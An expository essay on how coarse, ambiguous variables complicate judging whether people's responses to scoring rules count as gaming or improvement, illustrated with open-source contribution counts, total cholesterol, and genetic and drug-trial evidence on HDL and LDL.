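# Ambiguous manipulations and the choice of causal variables in judging gaming

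## Gaming, improvement and interventions on a feature

A scoring rule turns measured facts about a person into a score, which is used to decide whether they get a job, a loan or a school place. People who know the rule often change the facts it uses. Researchers call such a change improvement if it raises the real quality behind the score, and gaming if it raises only the score. The distinction is causal because it depends on how changing the measured fact affects the quality itself. It is hard to apply when one measured fact combines several others. Total cholesterol, for instance, is a sum of parts that affect the heart differently, so lowering it can mean several actions with different results. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call the manipulation of such a variable ambiguous.

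*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) uses the running example of a software company that filters job applicants partly by how much they have contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and help to write. The number of contributions is a feature, meaning a measured quantity that enters the score. The outcome, Y, is what the company cares about, in this case skill as a software engineer. Applicants who hear about the rule will contribute more, which the company should welcome only if contributing makes them better engineers.

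### How people respond to a rule

The usual model of the response comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which begins with school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with a pupil's success, so a school might want to select on it. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy many that nobody reads. The paper models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). Contestant, who knows f, then changes the original features x to the x′ that maximizes f(x′) − c(x, x′), where c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. Going from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so a rejected Contestant moves only if some accepted x′ costs less than 2 to reach.

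Jury's payoff in the game depends on giving Contestant the correct label for Contestant's *original* features, so changing those features can never count as an improvement. The model makes no distinction between a family that buys fifty books and reads them to the children and one that leaves fifty books unread in the attic. Much of the early work in computer science likewise treated adaptation as something a good classifier should resist.

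Miller and colleagues keep the model of behaviour and drop that attitude to it. In their version a person with features x chooses, from a set of available actions, the action a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x),

the score after the change minus the cost of making it. The result is the person's best response, written Δ(x, f). Suppose that each contribution adds one point to the score, and that making a further contributions costs effort worth a²/20 points. The difference a − a²/20 is largest at a = 10, so every applicant adds ten contributions and stops. Nobody has to be a perfect calculator for the theory to work: the main results of Miller and colleagues need only people who secure some fixed fraction of the best net reward on offer.

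### Structural causal models and do(X = x)

The company can use the best response to predict what applicants will do, but it needs a structural causal model to predict what will happen to their skill. This model has an equation for each variable, which expresses the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term for everything the model leaves out. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

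Two graphs are plausible in the hiring case. X is the number of contributions, Y is skill, and U_X and U_Y are noise. If contributing builds skill, the graph is X → Y, and the equations might be X := U_X and Y := 0.5X + U_Y. If skilled people simply like to contribute, the graph is Y → X, and the equations might be Y := U_Y and X := Y + U_X (the numbers in both cases are invented). Contributions and skill are correlated under either graph, so a correlation in the company's records does not show which one is right.

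An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. To work out its effect, one replaces the equation for X with X := x, keeps every other equation and solves the system again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it sets the flame regardless of the gas knob and the igniter. This changes how the meat cooks but doesn't move the knob, because intervening on a variable changes its effects but not its causes.

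Suppose an applicant has 10 contributions and a skill of 8, and we apply do(X = 20). Under the graph X → Y, her noise term U_Y must be 3, since 0.5 × 10 + 3 = 8, so her skill rises to 0.5 × 20 + 3 = 13. Under the graph Y → X, the equation for skill does not contain X, so her skill stays at 8. This calculation is counterfactual because it holds her noise terms fixed and gives the skill that this particular applicant would have had with 20 contributions.

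Setting a variable differs from observing its value. Even under the graph Y → X, where skill (Y) affects the number of contributions (X) but not the reverse, an employer who sees that someone has 20 contributions has good evidence of skill, although raising the number to 20 would not increase skill. Causal modellers write P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y when X is observed to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y when X is set to x.

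An intervention on X must also be surgical, meaning that it may affect Y only through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of an experimenter who gives patients a useless drug and sees them recover because they expect to. Taking the drug is correlated with recovery even though the experimenter decided who took it, because giving patients the drug affected their recovery through their expectations. Similarly, if an applicant takes a programming course in order to contribute more, the course may improve her skill whether or not the contributions do.

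### The definition of Miller, Milli and Hardt

Miller and colleagues combine the model of behaviour with the model of causes. People best-respond to the rule f, each response is an intervention on their features, and the structural equations then deliver the new outcome. The improvement that f incentivises is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y before they respond],

where E is the average over the population. The first term is an average of counterfactuals: for each person with features x, the value Y would have taken had those features been Δ(x, f) instead. If I(f) > 0, the rule incentivises improvement. Otherwise it incentivises gaming. In the example every applicant adds ten contributions, so I(f) = 0.5 × 10 = 5 if contributing builds skill, and I(f) = 0 if it does not. The rule, the applicants and their behaviour are the same in both cases. Only the arrow differs.

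Miller and colleagues informally describe gaming as a response that changes the prediction but not the outcome. The "otherwise" in their formal definition also covers rules that do harm. If applicants neglect their studies to collect contributions and average skill falls by 2, then I(f) = −2, which is gaming by the formula but neither gaming nor improvement by the informal description. Oddly, a rule that nobody responds to also counts as gaming, because I(f) = 0. It is more useful to reserve the word for responses that raise the score without raising the outcome, whether the outcome stays the same or gets worse.

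I(f) is also an average, so it can hide harm to individuals. If half the applicants gain 6 points of skill and the other half lose 2, then I(f) = 2 and the rule incentivises improvement, even though it harmed half the applicants. Miller and colleagues also define an individual version, I(f; x), which compares the expected outcome before and after for people who share the features x. They warn that the labels "gaming" and "improvement" tend to carry a moral judgement made from the standpoint of whoever runs the system, and that people may have legitimate reasons for wanting some control over a rule used to make decisions about them.

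### Causal and non-causal features

Miller and colleagues divide features into causal and non-causal ones. A feature is causal if arrows lead from it to the outcome Y, so that changing the feature can alter Y. A non-causal feature may predict Y very well, because it is an effect of Y or shares a cause with it, but changing it changes only the score.

Miller and colleagues prove that finding good incentives is at least as hard as finding out what causes what, so anyone who designs incentives has to sort causal features from non-causal ones. Suppose a procedure takes the data and the effort each change requires, and returns either a rule that incentivises improvement or the result that no such rule exists. It can then be used to find the causal direction between any two directly connected variables, V and W. W is treated as the outcome, V is assumed to take no effort to change, and everything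 else is assumed to take a prohibitive amount. V causes W if the procedure finds a rule, and W causes V if it doesn't. Running this test once for each connected pair gives the direction of every arrow in the causal graph, provided that for every arrow some change in the cause raises the average of the effect. Sorting the features does not by itself settle whether a rule leads to gaming or improvement, however, because a rule that uses only a non-causal feature can still bring improvement when people find it easiest to respond by changing a causal one.

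Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) still use this division in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. They consider a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. In their example, income is a causal feature, while education predicts repayment only because both reflect socioeconomic status. Changing a causal feature is improvement, and changing a feature that affects the prediction but not repayment is gaming. They prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier restricted to causal features makes no errors once people have adapted. The main condition is that applicants are able to change their features enough that hidden factors can no longer determine whether they repay.

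This is useful advice for a bank, but it assumes that each feature belongs wholly to one class, and income may not. An applicant can raise their income with a permanent promotion or with a month of overtime just before applying, and the two are unlikely to have the same effect on repayment over ten years.

### Coarse variables and their components

The count of open-source contributions, X, likewise combines substantial patches, which fix a fault or add a function, with trivial edits, which correct spelling mistakes in the documentation. If S is the number of patches and T the number of trivial edits, then X = S + T. A variable that is a function of finer variables is a coarse variable. The finer variables are its components, and the function that computes it from them, here addition, is the aggregation map. *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs (DAGs)* (Berrie,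 Arnold and colleagues, 2022) lists other forms that are common in health research, including ratios such as waist-to-hip ratio and categories such as macrosomia, a yes-or-no label computed from birthweight.

The equation X = S + T looks like a structural equation, but it defines the total rather than describing what causes it. Patches are part of the total; they do not cause it to rise in the way that practice causes skill to rise. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) calls the relation definitional and concludes that no experiment can break it. An intervention can override an ordinary structural equation, as the kerosene overrode the gas knob, but nobody can set S to 5, T to 5 and X to 30. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) makes the same point with the hours of a day. Work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24 hours, so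 no one can set all four to seven hours or lengthen one without shortening another.

Fixing the components also fixes the coarse variable, but a given value of the coarse variable may be compatible with many different component values. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) gives a neuroscience example in which the exact firing times of all the neurons determine whether a 30 Hz rhythm is present, but producing the rhythm does not determine when each neuron fires.

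Treating a definitional link as a causal one leads to mistakes. Two totals that share a component, such as X + Y and Y + Z, will correlate even when X, Y and Z are unrelated. Berrie and colleagues therefore draw a fully determined variable with a double outline and use double lines for the arrows into it. They recommend putting the whole and its parts into the diagram before choosing which to analyse.

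A realisation is the particular change in components that someone makes to change the coarse variable. The applicant who goes from 10 contributions to 20 may add ten patches, ten spelling corrections or any mixture. Suppose that her first ten contributions were all patches and that only patches build skill, so that Y := 0.5S + U_Y, where Y is her skill and S is her number of patches. Ten more patches would then raise her skill from 8 to 13, while ten spelling corrections would leave it at 8. The intervention do(X = 20), which sets her total contributions to 20, doesn't specify which of these changes she makes.

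To put a number on the effect of do(X = 20), one has to say how often each realisation occurs when X takes that value. That is the realisation distribution. If half of such applicants write patches and half correct spelling, expected skill after the change is 10.5. Tsao and colleagues give the general linear case. If Y depends on components A₁, …, Aₖ with weights β₁, …, βₖ, and the noise averages zero, then

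E[Y | do(A = a)] = β₁E[A₁] + … + βₖE[Aₖ],

where the averages on the right come from the realisation distribution for A = a. That distribution may include only combinations that really add up to a. It must also describe components that someone has set, cut off from their usual causes. Simply waiting for people whose total happens to be a would be observation, and could pass off a shared cause as an effect. Every causal claim about an aggregate, Tsao and colleagues argue, presupposes some such distribution, though researchers seldom state it.

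### The assumption that it does not matter how

Standard causal theory doesn't use a realisation distribution because it assumes that none is necessary. Spirtes and Scheines write that the various accounts of intervention agree that when we set a variable, "it matters not how we set it". They consider this a problem because it often does matter. In statistics, Donald Rubin made the same assumption when he required that a treatment have the same result whatever mechanism assigns it. Tyler VanderWeele later named this requirement treatment variation irrelevance.

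I(f) relies on the same premise, because it is defined using *the* value that Y would take if a person's features were Δ(x, f), and when a feature is coarse there may be no single such value. On the interventionist reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "if X were 20, Y would be 13" is true only if every intervention that sets X to 20 leads to 13. For the applicant above, that sentence is false because spelling corrections leave her at 8, and "if X were 20, Y would be 8" is false because patches take her to 13. So the question of whether she would be improving or gaming by raising her count to 20 has no answer until someone specifies which contributions she would make.

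## Total cholesterol: one manipulation, several effects

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles called lipoproteins, which doctors divide into low-density lipoprotein (LDL), or "bad" cholesterol, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), or "good" cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines treat total cholesterol as a combination of the two and imagine researchers who know only the total. The researchers conclude from observational data that high cholesterol causes heart disease, and they recommend low-cholesterol diets. Unknown to them, LDL causes the disease and HDL prevents it. Different diets change the two kinds in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give different results, which the researchers cannot explain.

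Lowering total cholesterol is an ambiguous manipulation because different combinations of HDL and LDL levels can produce the same total. Spirtes and Scheines invent probabilities for the example so that one can calculate how much the ambiguity matters.

### The example in numbers

HDL and LDL are each low or high. HDL is high with probability .2 and LDL with probability .4, independently. Total cholesterol is Low if both are low, High if both are high, and Medium if exactly one is high. The last two columns give the probability of heart disease in two versions of the example. In the first version, high HDL lowers the risk and high LDL raises it, while in the second the risk depends only on total cholesterol.

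| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Heart disease, first version | Heart disease, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | Low | .48 | .4 | .1 |
| high | low | Medium | .12 | .1 | .3 |
| low | high | Medium | .32 | .8 | .3 |
| high | high | High | .08 | .3 | .8 |

In the first version the rate of heart disease in the whole population is

.48 × .4 + .12 × .1 + .32 × .8 + .08 × .3 = .484.

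Suppose someone sets everybody's total cholesterol to Medium. If they do it by making HDL high and LDL low, the rate of heart disease falls by more than half, to .1. If they make LDL high and HDL low, the rate rises sharply, to .8. Both are correct ways to carry out do(total = Medium), despite their opposite effects.

Mixtures of the two give everything in between. Let q be the share of people who reach Medium through high LDL. Then

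P(heart disease | do(total = Medium)) = .8q + .1(1 − q) = .1 + .7q.

This is above the population rate of .484 when q is more than about .55 and below it when q is lower, so even the direction of the effect depends on the realisation distribution.

In the same example, a person can respond to a scoring rule by improving or by gaming it. Suppose a health insurer gives a discount to customers whose total cholesterol is Medium or lower. A customer with high HDL and high LDL has a .3 probability of heart disease and doesn't qualify. She can qualify by lowering her LDL, which cuts her risk to .1, or by lowering her HDL, which raises it to .8. Either way, the insurer records the same change from High to Medium.

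Only the value Medium is ambiguous. The total can be Low in only one way and High in only one way, so setting it to Low always gives .4 and setting it to High always gives .3. A variable can therefore be ambiguous at some values and not at others.

### Four answers to one question

Spirtes and Scheines consider four possible answers to the question of how setting total cholesterol to Medium affects heart disease. If one knows nothing about how the change will happen, the most informative answer is the whole range of results, which is that the probability of heart disease will be .1 or .8. But only someone who knows about HDL and LDL and what each does can give this answer. Spirtes and Scheines think it quite plausible that people who manipulate a total often don't know that it has parts.

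A Bayesian would put a prior probability on the components and average over them. The result is a single number that depends heavily on the prior. If the two realisations seem equally likely, q is .5 and the answer is .45, slightly below the population rate. If the prior matches the population, where people with high LDL make up .32 of the .44 who have a Medium total, q is about .73 and the answer is about .61, well above the population rate. Neither prior is unreasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the manipulation helps.

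One can also answer "can't tell". This discards some information, since the range at least rules out a probability of .9, but it is honest, and someone who suspects hidden components can give this answer without knowing what they are.

The remaining answer is to report one of the possible results, such as .1, without indicating that others exist. Spirtes and Scheines call this misleading, and it is what a randomised trial would produce. Suppose a trial randomly assigns patients to a drug that brings their total to Medium by raising HDL and lowering LDL. About 10% of them develop heart disease. A second trial uses a drug that reaches the same total by lowering HDL and raising LDL, and about 80% do. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike at the start, so each trial correctly measures the effect of its own drug. The mistake is to report either result as the effect of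 total cholesterol, and it would not be detectable from either trial's data.

Two such trials would look like a failure to replicate. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that such hidden structure may explain why some experiments in psychology and medicine can't be repeated, and why some observational and experimental studies disagree. They also think it limits meta-analysis, the pooling of results from several studies. Averaging the two trials above would give .45, which is not the effect of either drug.

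### When only the total matters

In the second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is .1 when the total is Low, .3 when it is Medium and .8 when it is High, whichever component is responsible. There are still two ways to set the total to Medium, but both give a probability of .3. Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect determinate. The researchers who knew only about total cholesterol would have made no mistake here, and an insurer could reward a lower total without asking how customers achieved it.

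The insurer would have to care about nothing except heart disease, however. The example also contains two other illnesses. Disease 1 depends on HDL alone, with probability .9 when HDL is high and .2 when it is low. Disease 2 depends on LDL alone, with probability .8 when LDL is high and .3 when it is low. People who reach Medium through high HDL therefore have a .9 probability of Disease 1 and a .3 probability of Disease 2, while those who reach it through high LDL have probabilities of .2 and .8. The same manipulation of the same variable has a determinate effect on heart disease and indeterminate effects on the other two. It makes little sense to ask whether total cholesterol is an ambiguous variable without naming an outcome. (A later section gives the formal conditions for a single effect, which total cholesterol fails in the first version.)

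This harmless case conflicts with an assumption that researchers commonly make when they infer causes from data. Their methods check which variables are statistically independent and rely on two principles to connect independence with causal arrows. Under the causal Markov principle, once we know a variable's direct causes, the variables that it doesn't affect give no further information about it. Conversely, the causal faithfulness principle requires every independence in the data to follow from the arrows in the graph rather than from a numerical coincidence.

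In the second version, once we know someone's total cholesterol, learning their HDL and LDL gives no further information about heart disease. The graph's arrows from HDL and LDL to heart disease do not imply this independence. It holds only because the two middle rows of the table contain exactly the same number, and it would disappear if one of them were .31. Faithfulness rules out such coincidences, so it entails that the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease is *not* determinate. Spirtes and Scheines therefore adopt a modified principle that allows equalities of this kind.

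The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact coincidences have probability zero if the sizes of effects are drawn from a continuous range. This is persuasive when two unrelated effects happen to match, but much less so when the mechanism responds to a total. For example, the strain on a lift's cable depends on the passengers' combined weight, so it is no coincidence that swapping one passenger for another of the same weight leaves the strain unchanged.

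### How allowing for ambiguity weakens causal conclusions

Spirtes and Scheines next ask what an investigator could learn by measuring total cholesterol, heart disease, Disease 1 and Disease 2, but not HDL or LDL. Each of the four variables might affect each of the other three, so there are twelve questions to answer. Spirtes and Scheines compare the answers from a method that assumes every manipulation is unambiguous with those from a method that allows for ambiguity.

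In the first version of the example, the method that assumes unambiguous manipulations finds no effect in six of the twelve cases and returns "can't tell" in the other six. Once the investigator allows for ambiguity, four of the six findings of no effect change to "can't tell". These four are the effects of total cholesterol on Disease 1 and Disease 2, and the effects of heart disease on Disease 1 and Disease 2. The method still finds that Disease 1 and Disease 2 don't affect each other.

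The retreat is justified because two of the abandoned conclusions were false, namely that total cholesterol does not cause Disease 1 and that it does not cause Disease 2. The two diseases are unrelated in the whole population. Among people with a Medium total, however, those with high HDL must have low LDL, so those with Disease 1 are less likely to have Disease 2. When two unrelated variables become related among people who share a value of a third, the standard inference is that the third is a common effect of their causes, and so causes neither. That inference fails for total cholesterol because HDL is part of it, and raising the total by raising HDL increases the probability of Disease 1 from .2 to .9. Heart disease shows the same statistical pattern, and an investigator who admits that measured variables may have hidden parts can't rule out that heart disease has them too.

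Data from the second version support more, because the method can predict how setting total cholesterol affects heart disease even when it allows for ambiguity. The predicted rate of heart disease at a given total is the rate observed among people who already have that total. Allowing for ambiguity removes only the two conclusions about total cholesterol's effects on Disease 1 and Disease 2.

These two cases are easy because existing algorithms remain reliable if one reinterprets their output by simple rules. In harder cases that Spirtes and Scheines describe, such as when Disease 1 and Disease 2 are related only through another measured variable, no such reinterpretation is both reliable and informative. The data contained a warning sign in every hard case they examined, but they had no proof that it always would, and they left open whether a feasible general algorithm exists.

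### Does HDL protect the heart?

Spirtes and Scheines stipulate that HDL prevents heart disease. Observational data are consistent with this. *CANHEART* reports that each increase of one standard deviation in HDL cholesterol is associated with 38% lower odds of heart attack (an odds ratio of .62). But people with high HDL may differ from others in many ways that protect them.

Genetic studies come closer to an experiment because parents pass on gene variants more or less at random. Carriers and non-carriers of a variant that changes HDL should therefore be alike in most other respects. If HDL protects against heart attacks, carriers of a variant that raises it should have fewer of them. This method, called Mendelian randomisation, assumes that the variant affects the risk of heart attack only through HDL, which is the requirement that an intervention be surgical.

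Benjamin Voight and colleagues ran one of the largest such studies in 2012. They first analyzed a variant of the gene *LIPG* that raises HDL cholesterol by about .29 standard deviations without changing LDL or triglycerides (another blood fat), according to *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoprotein*. This is about as specific as a natural intervention on HDL gets. Based on observational data, Voight and colleagues expected carriers to have an odds ratio for heart attack of .87. *High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox* reports that they compared 20,913 people who had suffered heart attacks with 95,407 who had not, and found an odds ratio of .99, with a 95% confidence interval from .88 to 1.11. The interval only just excludes the expected figure, but the estimate is almost exactly 1, which would mean no effect.

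The second analysis combined fourteen common variants into a score for genetically high HDL and tested it in 12,482 cases and 41,331 controls. A one-standard-deviation increase gave an odds ratio of .93 for heart attack, with an interval from .68 to 1.26. This interval includes a useful benefit, but not the .62 found in observational studies. A similar score for LDL gave an odds ratio of 2.13, higher than the observational figure of 1.54, so the method could detect an effect of LDL cholesterol on heart attacks.

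Evidence from people with genetically low HDL is similar. *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* describes a study by Ruth Frikke-Schmidt and colleagues of three groups from Copenhagen, which included carriers of any of four mutations that disable the gene *ABCA1*. Carriers had 17 mg/dL less HDL cholesterol than other people throughout their lives. Across one of the groups as a whole, a difference of that size was associated with a 70% higher rate of heart disease. But the carriers' odds ratio for heart disease was .93. This estimate is imprecise, with an interval from .53 to 1.62, but it does not support the idea that low HDL itself causes heart disease.

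The results differ from gene to gene, so we can't conclude that HDL neither harms nor helps. The table combines the *LIPG* result with those that *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* lists for four other genes.

| Gene | Effect of the variant on HDL cholesterol | Heart disease in carriers |
|---|---|---|
| *LIPG* | higher | no clear change |
| *SCARB1* | higher | more |
| *CETP* | higher | less |
| *ABCA1* | lower | no clear change |
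| *LCAT* | lower | no clear change |

There are two ways to read this pattern. HDL cholesterol may have no effect, in which case the *SCARB1* and *CETP* variants must act on the heart by some other route. This is quite possible, because many of the variants that change HDL also change other blood fats. HDL cholesterol would then be an unambiguous variable with zero effect. Alternatively, the effect of HDL may depend on how it changes, which would make it an ambiguous variable, as total cholesterol was. The gene-by-gene results fit both readings, and on either one the general claim that raising HDL protects the heart is false.

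Studies of HDL particles support the second reading. HDL cholesterol is also a total, the sum of the cholesterol in particles of different sizes. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* describes a Mendelian randomisation study by Prats-Uribe and colleagues in which more cholesterol in large HDL particles was associated with a higher risk of cardiovascular disease, and more cholesterol in medium-sized particles with a lower risk. Zhao and colleagues also found medium and small particles protective. If these findings are right, an increase in HDL cholesterol could help or harm depending on which particles carry the extra cholesterol. This evidence is newer and more limited than the evidence on LDL, and genetic variants that affect one particle size without affecting other blood fats must be hard to find.

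### Drugs that raise HDL

Drug companies have tested the idea directly. The body uses a protein called CETP to move cholesterol from HDL to other lipoproteins. Blocking CETP therefore raises HDL, and several companies developed drugs that do this, hoping to prevent heart attacks.

Pfizer's torcetrapib was the first CETP inhibitor to reach a large trial. It raised HDL substantially, but Pfizer ended the trial in 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug than on placebo. *Novel Approaches to Lipid Management* attributes the failure to off-target toxicity, meaning harm unrelated to blocking CETP. If so, torcetrapib was a poor test of whether raising HDL helps, since it was not a surgical intervention. The companies behind dalcetrapib and evacetrapib stopped their trials for futility, meaning that the results so far showed no realistic prospect of a benefit. *CANHEART* concluded that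 drugs which raise HDL, including niacin as well as the CETP inhibitors, had consistently failed to improve clinical outcomes. In 2017, however, a very large trial of anacetrapib found modestly fewer coronary events. Anacetrapib also lowers LDL, which could account for the benefit on its own.

Obicetrapib, the newest drug in the class, poses the same problem more acutely. *Lipoprotein(a) in Cardiovascular Diseases and Emerging Therapeutic Strategies* summarises its first phase 2 trial, in which patients took the drug for twelve weeks. At the 10 mg dose, HDL cholesterol rose by 179% and LDL cholesterol fell by 45%. ApoB, the protein that LDL and related particles carry, fell by 34%, and lipoprotein(a), a particle similar to LDL, fell by 33%. If such a drug prevents heart attacks, that result alone doesn't show which of the four changes was responsible.

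The larger trials that followed measured LDL first of all:

- BROADWAY recruited patients at 188 sites in China, Europe, Japan and the United States, as *Effect of obicetrapib, a potent cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitor, on p-tau217* records. All had cardiovascular disease or an inherited form of high cholesterol, and their LDL was still too high on the most treatment they could tolerate. After 84 days LDL had fallen by 29.9% on obicetrapib and risen by 2.7% on placebo. *Optimal Medical Therapy Targeting Lipids and Inflammation for Secondary Prevention* gives a confidence interval for that difference from 29.5 to 35.8 percentage points.
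- BROOKLYN enrolled 354 adults with the inherited condition and gave two of them obicetrapib for every one on placebo, for a year, according to *Obicetrapib and lipoprotein(a) levels in patients at high cardiovascular risk*. LDL was 36.3% lower than on placebo after 84 days and 41.5% lower after a year.

Regulators have approved the drug on these results for lowering LDL, although companies once developed this class of drugs to raise HDL. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation)* (2026), issued in July, states the benefit as lower LDL cholesterol and doesn't mention HDL. European approval followed in September and, according to Gesund.at's *Neue Therapieoption zur LDL-C-Senkung* (2026), brought CETP inhibition back into clinical practice. The MHRA's *Obicetrapib approved to lower LDL-cholesterol in adults with primary hypercholesterolaemia* (2026) announced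 British approval in November, also for lowering LDL.

Nobody yet knows whether obicetrapib prevents heart attacks. PREVAIL, a trial with more than 9,500 patients, is testing this. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), the drug's developer, expects an interim result in the first quarter of 2027. If the trial doesn't stop then, it should finish by the end of that year, according to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026*. In a pooled analysis of two other trials, BROADWAY and BROOKLYN, NewAmsterdam Pharma reports 23% fewer major cardiovascular events on the drug. The company attributes 84.5% of that reduction to lower LDL and lipoprotein(a) together, and most of it to LDL. Although obicetrapib more than doubles HDL, even its developer doesn't credit HDL with the reduction. The pooled analysis is weak evidence, because it comes from the company and from trials designed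 to measure LDL.

### LDL and lipoprotein(a) for comparison

The evidence for a determinate effect is stronger for LDL. Kausik Ray, a professor at Imperial College London who has led several trials of lipid drugs, was interviewed by Campbell (2026) in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*. He says that lowering LDL by five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular disease, and that the benefit follows the size of the reduction, with about 22% less risk for every 38 mg/dL. If five ways of lowering LDL have the same effect, a sixth probably will too. American regulators relied on this reasoning in July 2026 when they approved enlicitide, a pill that lowers LDL by more than half, before any trial had shown that it prevents heart attacks.

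Torcetrapib is an obvious objection to Ray's generalisation, because it also lowered LDL and patients still died. The generalisation survives if another effect of the drug caused the harm. This defence needs separate evidence of that effect, because otherwise one could use it for every drug that failed. There was some evidence for torcetrapib, which raised blood pressure. The MHRA also lists high blood pressure as a common side effect of obicetrapib, although *Novel Approaches to Lipid Management* found no sign of torcetrapib's toxicity in the trials so far.

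Lipoprotein(a) shows why conclusions about drugs should not be drawn too quickly from genetic evidence. Genetic studies have long indicated that it causes cardiovascular disease. The first large trial of a drug aimed at it, pelacarsen, reported in November 2026. Among 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease and high lipoprotein(a), the drug did not significantly reduce deaths, heart attacks, strokes and urgent operations. Ray still considers lipoprotein(a) a cause, and suggests that lowering it may work only at higher starting levels, over longer periods or in people whose other risks remain uncontrolled. A gene variant changes a blood fat from birth, whereas a drug changes it in late middle age, so they are different realisations of the same change. The same caution applies to the genetic evidence against HDL. The failed HDL drugs matter because they tested the effect of changing HDL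 later in life, though none tested it cleanly.

### What the medical evidence does to the example

In Spirtes and Scheines's example, setting total cholesterol would still be an ambiguous manipulation if HDL had no effect on heart disease. Suppose the probability of heart disease is .4 when LDL is low and .8 when it is high. Setting total cholesterol to Medium then gives a probability of .4 if HDL is the high component and .8 if LDL is. These probabilities differ less than they do when HDL is protective.

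The evidence does undermine the idea that dividing total cholesterol into HDL and LDL must produce two variables with one effect each. LDL may come close to having a single effect, but HDL cholesterol probably has either several effects or none. A later section on choosing variables discusses how much further to divide it.

Many of the risk scores doctors use count high HDL in a patient's favour. A patient who could raise their HDL the way the *LIPG* variant does would be gaming such a score, because the score would improve but, as far as anyone can tell, their risk of heart disease would not change. Raising HDL the way the *SCARB1* variant does would improve the score while making heart disease more likely. Blocking CETP might lower the patient's risk, but probably because it lowers LDL, and a drug that lowered LDL equally without changing HDL would help just as much.

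## How merging, splitting or redefining features reverses a verdict

In the insurance example, customers with the same recorded change in total cholesterol could cut their risk of heart disease or greatly increase it. A verdict can also flip without any change in behaviour, when someone merges two features into one, splits one into two, replaces one with another, or combines several outcomes into a single measure.

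### Merging and splitting

Take only the customers who start with high HDL and high LDL, whose risk of .3 falls to .1 if they lower LDL and rises to .8 if they lower HDL. Let q be the share who earn the discount by lowering HDL. If the outcome Y is freedom from heart disease, the improvement that the discount incentivises among these customers is

I(f) = .3 − (.1 + .7q) = .2 − .7q.

Whether the discount incentivises improvement or gaming depends on q, the share of customers who lower HDL. This follows from Spirtes and Scheines's numbers, though they do not discuss scoring rules. If one customer in five lowers HDL, I(f) is .06 and the discount incentivises improvement. If two in five do, I(f) is −.08 and the discount incentivises gaming, even though the insurer's data on total cholesterol are the same in both cases. The verdict changes at q = 2/7, or about 29%.

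If the insurer splits total cholesterol into HDL and LDL, the verdicts no longer depend on q. Lowering LDL reduces the risk both for people with high HDL (from .3 to .1) and for people with low HDL (from .8 to .4). Lowering HDL increases the risk both for people with low LDL (from .1 to .4) and for people with high LDL (from .3 to .8).

Merging can also produce a definite verdict that is wrong. Suppose the insurer doesn't know about HDL and LDL and relies on its records, in which 30% of people with a High total have heart disease, compared with about 61% of people with a Medium total, most of whom have high LDL. If it took these rates as the effect of total cholesterol, it would conclude that going from High to Medium roughly doubles the risk, and would cancel the discount. But a customer who makes that change by lowering her LDL cuts her risk by two thirds.

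Merging does no harm when only the total matters, as in the second version of the cholesterol example. But merging the outcome as well as the feature can make it unclear which causes the other. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider four variables, where X₁ causes Y₁ and Y₂ causes X₂, and then average the two Xs and the two Ys. Suppose a company scores pairs of engineers on their average number of open-source contributions, hoping to raise their average skill. The first engineer gains a point of skill from every contribution. The second contributes because she is already skilled, and learns nothing from it. Ten more contributions by the first engineer raise the pair's average contributions by 5 and their average skill by 5. Ten more by the second also raise average contributions by 5 but don't change average skill. Training the second engineer would raise average skill and, as a result, average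 contributions.

So contributions cause skill under some interventions on the averages, and skill causes contributions under others. It therefore makes no sense to ask which of the two graphs from the hiring example is correct for the averages. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that an intervention on either average is not well defined, and they believe that everyday causal talk is often about such variables.

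### Redefining a feature without losing information

A verdict can reverse even when every description contains the same facts, so the information lost in merging is not the only possible cause. In the earlier example, the applicant's skill is Y := 0.5S + U_Y, where S is her number of patches. She also makes T trivial edits, so her total number of contributions is X = S + T. Any two of S, T and X determine the third, so the company can record whichever pair it likes. Substituting S = X − T into the equation for skill gives the following effects.

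| Recorded features | Equation for skill | Effect of total (X) | Effect of patches (S) | Effect of trivial edits (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and T | Y = 0.5S + U_Y | not recorded | +0.5 | 0 |
| X and T | Y = 0.5X − 0.5T + U_Y | +0.5 | not recorded | −0.5 |
| X and S | Y = 0.5S + U_Y | 0 | +0.5 | not recorded |

Each effect is the change in skill when one recorded feature rises by one and the other stays the same. If the total (X) rises while trivial edits (T) stay the same, the applicant must have written a patch, so her skill rises by half a point. If the total rises while patches (S) stay the same, she must have corrected some spelling, so her skill doesn't rise. A company that records X and T will therefore class the total as causal, while one that records X and S will class it as non-causal. Both are right about the same applicants and predict skill equally well, so comparing their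 accuracy cannot settle which description to use.

The verdict on trivial edits also depends on which other feature is held fixed. They are harmless when it is patches but harmful when it is the total, because each additional trivial edit then takes the place of a patch.

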